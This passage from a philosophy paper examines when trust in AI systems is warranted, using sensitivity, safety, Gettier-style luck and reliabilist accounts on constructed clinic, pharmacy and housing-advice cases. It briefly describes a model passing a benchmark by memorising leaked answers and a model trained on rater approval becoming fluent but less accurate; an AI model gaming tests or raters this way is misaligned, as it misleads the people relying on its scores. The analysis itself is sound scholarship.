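Safety: *T* □→ *A*. In all the near worlds where the trustor trusts the system in the same way, it can keep the contract.

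Safety has to cover a range of near worlds. The nearest world is the actual one, so if only that world counted, anyone who trusted a good system would trust it safely.

The two formulas are not equivalent, even though each is the contrapositive of the other. Lewis showed that a "would" conditional can be true when its contrapositive is false. Suppose Boris stayed away from a party only because Olga was going. If Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone. But it is false that if Olga had not gone, Boris would still have stayed away.

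The clinic's program shows that either condition can hold without the other. Suppose only two faults could make it inaccurate. A damaged file would trigger a warning, and Ruth would stop using the program. A badly adjusted camera would give no sign, and she would carry on. We can assign these possibilities invented distances and count anything within 3 as near. At first the file fault is at distance 1 and the camera fault at 2. The clinic then buys sturdier equipment, which moves the file fault to 8 and the camera fault to 7.

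| | Nearest fault | Ruth's response to it | Near faults she would miss | Sensitive? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old equipment | damaged file | stops trusting | the camera | yes | no |
| New equipment | camera | goes on trusting | none | no | yes |

Oddly, buying better equipment has made Ruth's trust insensitive. But once the program is this robust, Ruth doesn't have to do anything for her trust to be safe. If the program's screen would lead Tom to trust it in every near world, and it is accurate in all of them, his trust is safe too.

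Whether that is acceptable depends on which beliefs safety covers. Sosa's version covers only the belief in question. Some of Williamson's versions also require the same method not to produce false beliefs about other things. In one example, Pat draws a card from a hat, reads that oranges are fruits and believes it. Pat then reads on the next card that America is a province of Australia, and believes that too. Pat's first belief could not easily have been false, but it came from a method that could easily have produced a false one. Tom's method has the same weakness if the clinic might well have bought an inaccurate program with an equally good screen.

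### When a good system would not win trust

Sensitivity and safety guard only against trusting an untrustworthy system. Nozick has a further condition for knowledge, called adherence, which requires that the person hold the belief in the nearest worlds where it is true. For trust, adherence means that the trustor would still trust the system in slightly different circumstances where it could keep the contract.

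Sofia tests each new program on 20 moles that a laboratory has already diagnosed, and rejects it after a single mistake. This protects her patients from bad programs, since one that is right 70% of the time has less than one chance in a thousand of passing. But a program that is right 95% of the time has only about a 36% chance of passing (0.95²⁰). The clinic's program is that accurate, and Sofia trusts it because it happened to pass. In about 64 of every 100 equally fair trials, she would have rejected it and her patients would have gone without a good program.

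Sensitivity and safety assess only existing trust, but adherence also applies to people who have no trust in a system. If a doctor refuses to use the mole program however good its record, her attitude fails adherence. Lee and See call the result disuse.

### The same method

Nozick saw that sensitivity needs a qualification. A grandmother sees her grandson when he visits and can tell that he is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was fine, to spare her worry. She would then believe he was well even if he were not, yet she clearly knows he is well, because she is looking at him. Nozick's solution is to hold the method fixed. *Sensitivity and Inductive Knowledge Revisited* (Melchior, 2021) formulates this by considering only worlds where the belief is false and the person uses the same method to check it. If the grandson came to visit looking ill, she would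 see it.

Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose Ruth borrows the mole program, tests it on 500 moles with laboratory diagnoses, and trusts it because it does well. If it had been inaccurate, its vendor would have refused to lend it and sent a charming salesman, who would have persuaded her to trust it anyway. Her trust is insensitive without the qualification, but it is sensitive relative to her own test, because an inaccurate program would have failed it.

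The grandmother's case and Hana's have the same structure. Each woman has a good source and a backup that would lead her to the same attitude, and holding the method fixed excludes the backup, just as keeping *L* at 0 did. Doing this lets us credit Ruth with a good method, but it doesn't protect the clinic from the salesman. We should hold the method fixed when judging whether her testing is sound, but not when judging whether she would end up trusting a bad program.

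It is also unclear how much detail a method's description should include. If Ruth's method is "looking at information about the program", it includes listening to the salesman, and her trust is insensitive again. If it is "running a test on which the program scores 95%", an inaccurate program can meet that description only by scoring 95% through a fluke. Ruth would still trust it, so her trust automatically fails the sensitivity condition. Zhao's *On Relativizing the Sensitivity Condition to Belief-Formation Methods* presents this as a general dilemma, in which broad descriptions still allow counterexamples and narrow ones make beliefs trivially insensitive. *Sensitivity theory and the individuation of belief-formation methods* finds a conflict between Nozick's conditions, because sensitivity needs narrow descriptions and adherence needs broad ones.

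For trust in AI, a workable compromise may be to describe the method as a procedure that could have led to either accepting or rejecting the AI, such as "try the program on 500 diagnosed moles and accept it if it gets at least 450 right". This suits Ruth, who follows a procedure, but it would be harder to write down a procedure for Tom's impression of a screen.

Melchior reports an objection by Luper that a method which can recommend a belief but never its opposite will always violate sensitivity. For example, a doctor might treat winning a prize for medical software as a reason to trust a program, but conclude nothing from losing, since good programs lose too. The prize can then lead her to trust a program but never to distrust one. Yet if the judges are careful, winning seems a good reason for trust.

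### The rubbish chute

The standard objection to sensitivity is that it rules out much of what people know by induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. In Sosa's example, Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of his high-rise building and, a little later, believes it is in the basement. Surely he knows this, but he would still believe it if the bag had snagged on the way down, which almost never happens. In Jonathan Vogel's example, 60 golfers play in a tournament with one very hard hole. Before play begins, a spectator knows that not all 60 will get a hole-in-one there, but would believe this even if they all went on to get one.

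Ruth is in Ernie's position whenever she relies on a test record. Jacovi and colleagues say that increasing extrinsic trust means justifying the claim that a model will generalise to unseen cases, and this is induction. If the nearest world in which the program fails is one where a file becomes corrupted overnight without warning, her trust is insensitive, even though it has been the standard example of warranted trust. The manipulation test avoids this result because the technician can choose to damage the program before anyone tests it, whereas under sensitivity the timing of the failure depends on which world is nearest.

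Kelly Becker accepts that induction yields insensitive beliefs and concludes that it never lets Ernie know where the bag is, only where it probably is. This view suits trust in AI fairly well, since Ruth's contract is about a rate of success. But it does not solve the problem of the corrupted file, which changes that rate.

Kevin Wallbridge replies that Ernie's belief is sensitive. On his view, when we imagine the bag somewhere else, we should let earlier events change too, rather than keep the past fixed and insert a miracle at the last moment. In Ruth's case, we would imagine that the program was badly made from the start, and the tests would then have exposed it.

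Melchior objects that people with equally good evidence can differ in whether their beliefs are sensitive. Sarah has seen Tim in a red T-shirt all day and believes, half an hour after they parted, that he is still wearing it. If Tim picked the shirt at random that morning and has no other with him, then in the nearest world where he is not in red, he picked another colour and Sarah saw it, so her belief is sensitive. If he always hikes in red and has since gone into town, then in the nearest such world he has just changed, and Sarah wrongly believes he is still in red. Her belief is then insensitive, though her evidence is the same.

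This is a serious objection to a theory of knowledge, but it is less damaging if the aim is to find out how well someone's trust is protected. Two doctors may have the same test record for their tools, though one uses a sealed device and the other uses a program that its vendor can change overnight. Their evidence is equally good, but the second doctor's trust is less well protected, and a condition that distinguishes the two cases is useful.

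### Which possibilities are near?

According to Oxford Bibliographies, the most common reaction to these problems was to replace sensitivity with safety. Bags almost never snag, so the possibility that Ernie's bag snags is not near, and Ernie could not easily have been wrong. Ruth's trust is likewise safe if files almost never become corrupted without warning. But this reply requires someone to decide which possibilities are near.

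A low probability is not enough to show that a possibility is remote. Most people deny that the holder of a lottery ticket knows, before hearing the result, that it will lose, although its chance of winning may be far smaller than the chance that Ernie's bag snags. If a win is a near possibility, a snag should be too, and Ernie does not know where his bag is. If a win is not a near possibility, the ticket holder does know that the ticket will lose.

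John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio point out that small chances add up, which is a problem for the suggestion that only events with a high chance should count as near. Suppose 1,000 clinics use the mole program and each has a one in 1,000 chance, independent of the others, of an undetected fault this year. The suggested rule counts a fault at any one clinic as remote, but the chance of a fault in at least one clinic is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A health service following the rule could therefore safely trust the program at each individual clinic but could not safely trust it at all 1,000 together.

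Williamson replies that safety means having no near possibility of error, not just a small risk of it. A person who was shot was not safe from being shot, however unlikely it was. If each clinic is free of near possibilities of error, so are all of them together. That preserves the logic, but it leaves a hospital with little to measure, because it cannot tell from a failure rate of one in 1,000 whether a failure is near. Williamson also accepts that whether a case counts as similar depends partly on whether we are inclined to call the belief knowledge. This does not hinder his aim of clarifying the structure of knowledge, but a hospital using safety to check its trust would already need an opinion on whether that trust was good.

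Some possibilities are near on any reasonable view, and they show that a contract needs a margin. Williamson observes that someone who judges a tree's height by eye does not know it to the inch, because the tree could easily have been an inch taller without looking any different. Suppose Ruth's contract requires an accuracy of at least 95%, and the program only just meets it. The program could easily have been 94% accurate, and it would still have had about a one in ten chance of scoring 95% or more on a test of 1,000 moles, so Ruth could easily have trusted it in error. If the contract requires only 90%, the same test gives her an ample margin, because a program that was right exactly 90% of the time would score 95% or more less than once in a million tests.

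*A possible worlds semantics for trustworthy non-deterministic computations* (Kubyshkina and Primiero, 2024) presents a formal theory of trustworthy AI that uses possible worlds without any notion of nearness. On this theory, a process is trustworthy with respect to an output if the output appears about as often as it should. If *a* is the output's theoretical probability and *f* is its frequency in *n* tests, the process is trustworthy if |*a* − *f*| ≤ ε(*n*), where ε(*n*) is a threshold that each field can set. The worlds used to measure *f* are the tests that someone has run.

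Their theory covers whether a system is trustworthy, but not what leads anyone to trust it, so it cannot replace sensitivity or safety. It also differs from the idea of keeping a contract, because it penalises deviation in both directions. For example, if *a* is 0.95 and ε is 0.02, a mole program that gets 99% of its cases right counts as untrustworthy.

Kubyshkina and Primiero count actual tests, so they don't have to rank possible worlds, but they still have to select tests. In their example, a program simulates 18 throws of a die. A three comes up once in the first six throws, as expected for a fair die, and twice in throws five to ten, which is double the expected rate. They see no contradiction, since the frequency depends on which tests one considers.

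## Trust that is right by luck

Sensitivity and safety came out of a long search for what separates knowledge from a belief that happens to be true. A three-page paper, *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, prompted much of that search. In it, Gettier (1963) argued against the view that a person knows something if they believe it, it is true, and they are justified in believing it.

In one of Gettier's cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he knows neither fact. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but it isn't knowledge. Gettier assumes only that a person can be justified in believing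 something false, and that the justification carries over to whatever they deduce from it.

In *Manifest Failure*, Turri (2011) mentions that the Indian philosopher Śrīharṣa constructed similar examples in the 1100s, and gives a recipe for making more, modelled on work by Linda Zagzebski. The recipe starts with a belief justified well enough to be knowledge, adds bad luck that would normally make it false, and then adds good luck that cancels the bad and makes the belief true. Smith's bad luck is that the president's assurance is wrong, and his good luck is the coins in his own pocket.

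The same pattern occurs in cases that don't involve belief. In another of Turri's examples, someone puts a cup of water in a microwave oven and presses start. A badly insulated wire catches fire and disables the part that heats the water. The fire then spreads and boils the water, so the person gets the intended result, but the oven didn't produce it.

### Where the luck comes in

Trust that is reasonable and turns out right is the counterpart of a justified true belief. It can turn out right by luck in whom the trustor picked, what the trustee did, or what else was nearby.

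Carter, in *Trust and Trustworthiness*, describes someone who foolishly trusts the one trustworthy person in a village of tricksters. The villager does what she was trusted to do because she is honest, so the only luck is in the choice of whom to trust. A patient is in the same position if they tap the first of 50 symptom-checking apps without looking at it and only the other 49 are worthless. This trust was never reasonable, so it isn't a full Gettier-like case. The causal definition correctly counts it as unwarranted, because the patient would have trusted the app just as much if it had been as bad as the rest.

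Carter gives a harder case in *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust*. Inspector Pazzi is hunting an art thief with the help of a museum curator, Dr Fell. He knows that Fell has always been trustworthy, unlike some of the other experts he could have asked. But the thief is Fell's lover, and Fell flips a coin to decide whether to betray Pazzi, which lands in Pazzi's favour. Pazzi chose well and got what he wanted, but his good choice does not explain why he got it. Carter compares him to an archer in an example by Ernest Sosa, whose skilful shot is blown off course by one gust of wind and back on course by another.

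Carter also considers a trustworthy borrower who repays a loan, but on this occasion only because of a threat. He holds that the lender's trust still does not achieve its aim, which is for the borrower to repay out of trustworthiness. Someone who merely relied on being repaid would need only the money.

The loan differs from Pazzi's case, where Fell's coin could easily have landed the other way. The threat, if anything, made repayment more certain, so the lender was hardly lucky to get the money back. The lender was right to expect repayment, but the money came for a reason unconnected with the one that made the trust sensible.

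Software can reach the right result in a similar way, when a second error cancels the first. In one of Carter's variations, a borrower enters the correct bank details, one electronic glitch starts to send the money to the wrong account, and a second glitch sends it to the right one. Suppose a camera fault at the skin clinic lightens a photograph of a melanoma, so the program labels it harmless. An error in the records system then swaps the label on that one file, so Ruth reads "suspicious" and acts correctly even though the program failed.

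*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) finds this kind of luck in AI systems that act correctly but explain their actions incorrectly. It compares them to Gettier cases, because the success came from something disconnected from the explanation, and warns against relying on systems whose successes are systematically lucky. The warning is sound, but a wrong explanation is weak evidence of luck. Many people can ride a bicycle and give a false account of how they balance. Similarly, if a program sorts moles by a dependable process but describes a different one, its successes are not lucky. They would be lucky only if the process it actually used could easily have produced wrong answers.

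### One sound product among many forgeries

The luck can also come from the surroundings, even when the trustor chooses sensibly and the trustee performs as it should. The model for such cases is an example in Goldman's *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976). Henry, who has excellent eyesight, is driving through the country and clearly sees a barn. He doesn't know that the district is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road, but he happens to be looking at a real barn. Goldman expects most people to say that Henry knows it is a barn until they hear about the facades, and then to withdraw that judgment.

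In a constructed version for software, Nadia buys a mole program from an online shop that lists 20 of them. Each listing shows a certificate in a respected laboratory's name, stating a measured accuracy of 95%. Nadia has good reason to rely on such certificates, so she picks a program at random, and it really is 95% accurate. The other 19 certificates are forgeries.

The program's accuracy produced the certificate, and the certificate produced Nadia's trust, so her trust is warranted under the causal definition. Her trust is also sensitive if we consider only this particular program. Its maker is honest, so if the program had been less accurate, the certificate would have shown a lower figure and she would have trusted the program less. But she had only a one in 20 chance of getting a sound program.

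Goldman would also consider programs other than this one. Suppose Sam sees Judy in the street and recognises her, but would also have taken her twin sister Trudy for Judy. If Trudy might well have been there instead, Sam doesn't know that he is looking at Judy. Likewise, the possibility of a different program behind an identical certificate threatens Nadia's trust. The manipulation test misses this possibility because it changes the system the trustor has and leaves the rest of the shop unchanged.

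Only some possible mistakes count against Nadia. In another of Goldman's examples, Oscar sees a dachshund and believes that it is a dog. He tends to mistake wolves for dogs, and wolves visit that field, but this hardly shows that he doesn't know the dachshund is a dog. Goldman therefore counts only alternatives that would have produced the same belief through much the same appearance. The forged certificates count because they look just like the real one. A smooth-talking salesman with a bad program might have fooled Nadia too, but that possibility doesn't count because her belief would have rested on a very different appearance, as Oscar's would have with a wolf.

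Philosophers disagree about whether luck in the surroundings matters. Turri doesn't share the intuition about Henry, and imagines a hooligan, also named Henry, who drives into the same district wanting to destroy a barn and blows up the same real barn with a bazooka. It seems plain that he knowingly destroyed a barn, so he must have known that it was one, and if he knew, so did the first Henry. Carter likewise thinks we can credit a trustor who chose competently in a place where the choice could easily have gone wrong.

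For Nadia, the answer depends on what she does next. Once she owns the sound program, the forgeries can't affect her patients. But if a hospital group asks her to buy programs for ten more clinics from shops like this one, she can expect nine or ten of the programs to be bad.

### A capable model and a leaked test

The problem may be in the evidence itself. In another constructed case, Amina, a hospital pharmacist, wants a language model to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. The contract is to classify at least 95% of new prescriptions correctly. She picks a model that scored 98% (392 of 400 questions) on a test written by a pharmacists' association. The association is well regarded, and she has no reason to doubt the result. On the hospital's own prescriptions the model is right 96% of the time, so it fulfills the contract.

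But someone had posted the test questions and answers on a website, and the text used to train the model included them. The model reproduced the answers from memory and garbled eight. The developer had also trained a cheaper model on the same text. That model would have scored 392 too, although it gets only 70% of new prescriptions right. The company chose between the two at the last minute.

Amina's position is close to Smith's. She has good reasons, something has gone wrong with them, and she is right anyway. The leak cut the link between the score and the ability it was supposed to measure, but it did not make the model any worse.

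Jacovi and colleagues say that people who validate a model with data assume that the data represent what they should, that little has changed since, and that a good result means the model has the capability being tested. The first two assumptions hold for Amina's test, because the questions are a fair sample of prescriptions, the answers are correct, and the drugs still interact as they did. The third is false, but Amina could not discover this from the questions themselves.

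Her trust also fails the manipulation test if the technician carries it out properly, by lowering the model's ability to judge new prescriptions while leaving the stored answers alone. The score then stays at 98%, and Amina's trust doesn't change. Shrinking the whole model might erase the stored answers too. The score and her trust would then both fall, and her trust would wrongly appear to depend on the model's capability. Woodward's conditions rule out that intervention because it also changes the stored answers, which are a second cause of the score.

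The model's capability was a backup. If the answers had not leaked, the model would have scored about 96% through its own ability, and Amina would have trusted it for a good reason. Hana's case was the reverse, since accuracy caused her trust and the maker's fame was the backup. Halpern's definition allows us to hold fixed only what actually happened, and the answers did leak, so the capability did not cause Amina's trust.

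Amina's trust also fails the sensitivity test, because she would still have seen a score of 98% and trusted the model if it had been incapable. Her trust is unsafe too, because the developer nearly sold the cheaper model. If the developer had never trained that model, and every model it might have sold was capable, her trust would be safe even though her evidence was worthless.

Leaks need not be complete. Let *L* be the share of the questions that leaked, and *p* the model's accuracy on questions it has not seen. If it gets 98% of the leaked questions right, its expected score is

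score = 0.98*L* + (1 − *L*)*p*.

With half the questions leaked, a model with *p* = 0.96 scores 97% and one with *p* = 0.70 scores 84%. If Amina trusts each model as much as its score suggests, her trust changes by half a point for each point of difference in real accuracy. In general, the dependence *s* equals 1 − *L*, so warrant falls as the leak grows and reaches zero when every question has leaked. If Amina knew how much had leaked, she could calculate the true accuracy *p* from the score, except when *L* = 1.

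### Fluent prose from a capable model

Amina's trust is unconnected to her model's capability. In the next constructed case, the two are very closely connected, but there is still a problem.

Jonas volunteers at a tenants' advice centre, where he uses a language model to answer questions about housing law. The contract is that the model gets 90 in 100 right. Jonas can't judge the law and never checks an answer, and he bases his trust entirely on how smoothly the answers read. The model's legal ability happens to make its prose more fluent. Its sentences follow on from each other when it can work out how one rule limits another, but they become repetitive and trail off when it can't.

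Suppose fluency is measured from 0 to 1 and equals the model's accuracy when there is no outside interference. Jonas's trust in the model equals its fluency.

| Version of the model | Accuracy | Fluency | Jonas's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| As supplied | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Retrained on less legal text | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| As supplied, with the prose deliberately roughened | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
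| Retrained on less legal text, then polished by a style program | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The manipulation test compares the first two rows. When someone lowers the model's capability by 30 points, Jonas's trust also falls by 30. The dependence is exactly 1, the same as Ruth's, so his trust is warranted under the causal definition, even in the stricter form that accounts for direction, size and range. The last two rows show what he is really responding to.

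Tom's trust in the mole program failed this test because his screen and the program's accuracy were separate effects of a large budget. For Jonas, the arrows form a single chain:

capability → fluency → trust

This chain may not hold for many real models, because legal ability and fluency may both come from general training, as accuracy and polish both came from the budget. A precise enough intervention would then lower the legal ability without changing the prose, and Jonas's trust would be unwarranted. But the definition should also give an acceptable answer where the chain does hold, and there it counts Jonas's trust as warranted, just as it does Ruth's.

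A second objection is that his reason isn't bad. If fluency depends on capability, it is evidence of capability, just as a test score is. That would be a fair defence of his colleague Petra, who goes by fluency because she compared 200 answers from different versions of the model with a lawyer's and found that the more fluent versions were right more often. Jonas goes by it because he likes smooth prose, and he would have done the same if smooth answers had been wrong more often. Both trust the model to the same degree and through the same chain from capability to fluency to trust, so the causal definition doesn't distinguish between them.

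The other two definitions can also count Jonas's lucky trust as warranted. If the model would most likely become incapable through a poor retraining, its prose would get worse too and Jonas would stop trusting it, so his trust is sensitive. If he could not easily have been dealing with a polished but incapable model, his trust is also safe.

In the verdicts below, we again judge sensitivity and safety by whether the trustee is able to keep the contract. We assume that the lender trusted the borrower because of a good record, and that Fell's competence and the borrower's means were never in doubt.

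| Case | Causal definition | Sensitivity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one honest villager | unwarranted | fails | fails if the tricksters count |
| Pazzi and Fell | warranted | passes | passes |
| The loan repaid under threat | warranted | passes | passes |
| Nadia's program among forgeries | warranted | passes | fails if the forgeries count |
| Amina's leaked test | unwarranted | fails | fails |
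| Jonas and the fluent model | warranted | passes | passes |

### The right cause by the wrong route

The causal theory of knowledge ran into the same difficulty long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Goldman (1967), in *A Causal Theory of Knowing*, proposed that Gettier's subjects lack knowledge because the fact that makes their belief true has nothing to do with why they believe it. For example, the coins in Smith's own pocket played no part in forming his belief about the ten coins. In another example, someone sees solidified lava and correctly concludes that a mountain erupted centuries ago. However, one man had removed all the lava left by the eruption, and another, who knew nothing of the eruption, had later put down fresh lava to make it look as if there had been one. On this account, the belief isn't knowledge because the eruption did not cause it.

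Goldman saw that a causal connection isn't enough for knowledge. In his example, a reporter observes an event and reports it correctly, but a misprint adds the word "not" to the printed sentence. A reader overlooks the "not" and believes that the event took place. An unbroken causal chain links the event to the belief, yet the reader doesn't know that the event took place. The two mistakes cancelled out, as in the double-luck recipe.

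He therefore required an "appropriate" connection. Where a belief rests on inference, the believer must correctly reconstruct the important links in the chain and have good grounds for each step. The reader of the misprint gets a link wrong. Someone who reconstructs the chain by a lucky guess doesn't have knowledge either. Jonas fails this condition whether he has never wondered why the prose is smooth or merely assumes that good writers know their law. Petra and Ruth meet it, because Petra has grounds for linking fluency to accuracy and Ruth knows that accurate programs get good test records.

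Jacovi and colleagues' definition has no such clause. It accepts any causal chain, as long as a change in trustworthiness would produce a change in trust. Adding the clause would exclude Jonas, but Goldman admits that it is hard to say in general which links are important. An experimenter could then no longer establish warrant just by changing a model and measuring trust, because warrant would also depend on what the trustor thinks and why.

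Turri gives an example to show that a belief can be true because the believer was competent and still not be knowledge. Sherlock Holmes has worked out that a Dr Hubble poisoned the victim. He sees that Watson, who is examining the scene competently but not brilliantly, will conclude that the murderer has a limp. To spare Watson's feelings, Holmes slips across the street and kicks Hubble so hard that he limps permanently. Watson's belief is now true because he proceeded competently, but he doesn't know that the murderer has a limp.

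To explain this, Turri distinguishes what happens because of a disposition from what manifests it. A glass that falls and breaks does so because it is fragile. If somebody catches a falling carafe because it is fragile, its fragility is also the reason it stays whole. Only the breaking manifests fragility. On his view, a person knows something when their having a true belief manifests their competence. Jonas is right about his model, but his being right does not manifest any skill at judging models. Turri's account is close to the idea behind apt trust. The distinction is limited as a test, however, because Turri treats manifestation as a basic notion that people already grasp and offers no way to measure it.

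### Luck after the trust has formed

The table also shows Pazzi's trust passing every test, although he escaped betrayal only because of a coin. Under the causal definition, warrant depends only on how the trust arose. Fell's long record produced Pazzi's trust, and nothing Fell did afterwards can change that. The swapped label doesn't affect Ruth's warrant either.

Pazzi's trust meets the sensitivity and safety conditions for a different reason. Both conditions concern what the trustee is able to do, and Fell was able to help throughout. The results change if the conditions instead concern whether the contract will be kept. Pazzi would have trusted Fell even if the coin had landed the other way, so his trust is insensitive to the outcome, but so is nearly all trust, since people have to decide before they know how things will turn out. Safety distinguishes better between cases. Pazzi's trust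 was unsafe because he could easily have trusted Fell and been betrayed, while the lender's was safe because the threat would have secured the money in any case.

The causal definition can't make this switch, because a future outcome cannot cause present trust. Goldman faced the same problem with knowledge of the future. In his example, a person who intends to go downtown on Monday says so on Sunday, and a friend believes it. The trip can't have caused the friend's belief, but the intention caused both, and Goldman counts that as a suitable connection. If the person changes their mind and a kidnapper then forces them downtown at gunpoint, the friend was right but didn't know, because the intention didn't cause the trip.

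The same idea would give a stronger definition of warrant, in which trustworthiness has to cause two things:

trustworthiness → evidence → trust

trustworthiness → the contract is kept

The loan fails on the second line because the threat replaced the borrower's honesty. Ruth's swapped label fails too. The Pazzi case also fails if Fell's trustworthiness includes his loyalty, which the coin replaced. If trustworthiness is only the ability to help, Fell's ability led to the help he gave, so the case satisfies even the stronger definition.

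The stronger definition is of little use to someone who has to decide today, because nobody could tell whether their trust was warranted until afterwards. As on the outcome view, each of the program's errors would also count against Ruth. It seems better to separate whether her trust was warranted from how it turned out. We can then say that her trust was warranted and that the program was wrong on this occasion, or that she was lucky.

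This kind of luck matters less the more often the trustor relies on the system. A program that is right 70% of the time has about a 3% chance of reading ten moles in a row correctly, and less than one chance in 50 million of reading 50 correctly. A busy clinic that uses a bad program for a year is therefore unlikely to be misled by lucky outcomes, but a tenant who asks a single question about an eviction easily could be.

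### Whether trust has to amount to knowledge

All these cases began as counterexamples to theories of knowledge. According to *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), trust in a machine sometimes has to meet the standard for knowledge, though one objection is that this standard is too high. In a well-known example the paper uses, statistics show that the Blue Bus company was most likely responsible for a bus crash. The statistics aren't enough to justify punishing the company or ending the search for witnesses, and a common explanation is that both require knowledge. By analogy, people who want to believe a program's outputs without further inquiry, and to act on them, must know that the outputs are correct. If believing them is more like a Gettier case, they shouldn't trust the program in that way.

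In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard draws the stricter conclusion that trusting generative AI is not a way to gain knowledge, because it is an unsafe source of information.

Both arguments are about particular pieces of information, but Ruth's contract is about a rate. Her trust in the contract can amount to knowledge even if no single reading gives her knowledge.

A designer may not need even that much. Jacovi and colleagues want users to be able to anticipate what a model will do, and for that it could be enough that trust rises and falls dependably with capability. Suppose the advice centre has 40 volunteers like Jonas. If a careless update makes the model worse at housing law, its prose will also get worse, and all 40 will begin to rely on it less. None of them has a good reason for adjusting their trust this way, but the tenants are better protected than if the volunteers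 went by the logo. Amina's trust doesn't protect tenants in this way, because it doesn't vary with capability.

The reply fails once something can change the fluency of the answers without changing their legal accuracy. The two vary together dependably only while nobody is trying to win Jonas's trust. A competitor's style program would change fluency alone, and the developer's own training might too. If volunteers give higher ratings to answers that read well, and the developer trains the next version to earn high ratings, it may become more fluent without becoming more accurate. The centre could then end up with the polished version that is right 60% of the time, and Jonas would expect ten errors in 100 answers and get 40.

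It also fails, without any such change, when a single answer matters a great deal. Jonas's trust follows the average accuracy of each version, but the ten wrong answers in every 100 may read as smoothly as the other 90. A tenant with a week to respond to an eviction notice needs to know whether this answer is one of the ten. To find out, Jonas would have to look up the rule or ask a lawyer, and he does neither because he trusts the model.

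## Reliable assessment and competent trust

Jonas never assesses his model's grasp of housing law, so one way to exclude his trust is to require such an assessment. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) adds this requirement to the causal definition.

Ferrario's example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. His reliance is appropriate if he follows the system when it is right and his own judgment when it is wrong. He could do this by accident, so Ferrario also wants his reliance to be calibrated. For Lee and See, calibration meant that a person's level of trust matches the system's capabilities. For Ferrario, reliance is calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A footnote adds that, more precisely, the cause is an appropriate assessment of the system's objective capabilities. Bob meets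 this condition with one difficult image. He relies on the system only because he has studied an interface that shows its technical specifications and has learned from it roughly how accurate the system is.

capability → appropriate assessment → reliance

Jonas skips this middle step and trusts the AI because its prose is smooth. Petra's middle step is her comparison with the lawyer's answers.

Ferrario proposes to study calibration by changing a system's properties and measuring how reliance changes. Jonas would pass this test, as he passed the manipulation test. An experimenter could distinguish him from Petra by telling them both that a style program had rewritten the answers. Petra would then stop using fluency as a guide, while Jonas would still enjoy the prose.

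The word "appropriate" has to describe how someone reached the assessment. If it only meant "correct", Jonas would qualify, because he thinks the model is right 90% of the time and it is. To define an appropriate way of reaching an assessment, Ferrario points to process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.

### Confidence from a reliable process

One way to apply reliabilism to AI is to ask whether the AI itself is reliable. According to Juan Durán and Nico Formanek's "computational reliabilism", a person is justified in believing a computer's result if a reliable computation produced it. Ferrario, in *Through the Sands of Time*, objects that this is circular when a reliable AI system is defined as one whose predictions tend to deserve trust, because that definition already requires an account of what deserving trust is.

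Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, instead looks for reliability in the way people assess the system. The account adapts a theory by the philosopher W. H. Tang. It concerns credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1, in the proposition that a system is trustworthy. Suppose a company installs many copies of a system and sets a minimum standard for them. The copies start out alike, but their surroundings change, and after a while each has some objective chance *r* of still meeting the standard. A person's credence *c* is "vindicated" if *c* = *r*. It is justified if and only if it comes from a reliable assessment process, meaning one that tends to produce a high proportion of credences with

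|*c* − *r*| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance.

This *c* differs from the *q* of earlier sections. Ruth's *q* is 0.95, the probability she gives to any one reading being right. If the standard is an accuracy of at least 90%, she may be almost certain that the program meets it, so her *c* would be close to 1.

Suppose ten advice centres each run a copy of Jonas's model, and each copy is expected to answer 90 in 100 housing questions correctly. Local suppliers keep altering the copies, and four centres also use a program to edit the style of the answers. Jonas visits all ten centres and judges each copy by how well its answers are written. Another volunteer, Clara, asks each copy 100 questions, compares the answers with a lawyer's, and checks how often the supplier has altered the copy.

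| Copy | Style program | Chance of meeting the standard | Clara's confidence | Jonas's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | no | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 3 | no | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 4 | no | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 5 | no | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 6 | no | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 7 | yes | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 8 | yes | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| 9 | yes | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
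| 10 | yes | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With a tolerance of 0.10, Clara's credences are close enough for nine of the ten copies and Jonas's for six. If nine in ten counts as a high proportion and six in ten does not, all of Clara's credences are justified, including the one about copy 10, which falls outside the tolerance. None of Jonas's are justified, even though six of them are close enough.

Ferrario also proposes a measure of reliability, which gives each credence a score of 1 − |*c* − *r*|, averages the scores and divides by 1 + ε. Clara's average is 0.88 and Jonas's is 0.72, so their reliability is 0.80 and 0.65. The measure doesn't always match the definition. An assessor who was wrong by exactly 0.11 every time would average 0.89 and score higher than Clara, without a single credence inside the tolerance. Ferrario also allows a version that squares the errors, which widens the gap between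 this assessor and Clara because it gives more weight to her one large mistake.

Nobody knows the true chances except in invented examples. Ferrario suggests estimating them from a system's history, such as how often its developers have retrained it, how often it has broken down and how it performed in past tests.

### Which process, and over which systems?

On the six copies without a style program, Jonas is close enough every time, and his average score of 0.97 is slightly better than Clara's 0.96. So whether his confidence in copy 1 is justified seems to depend on whether copies 7 to 10 count.

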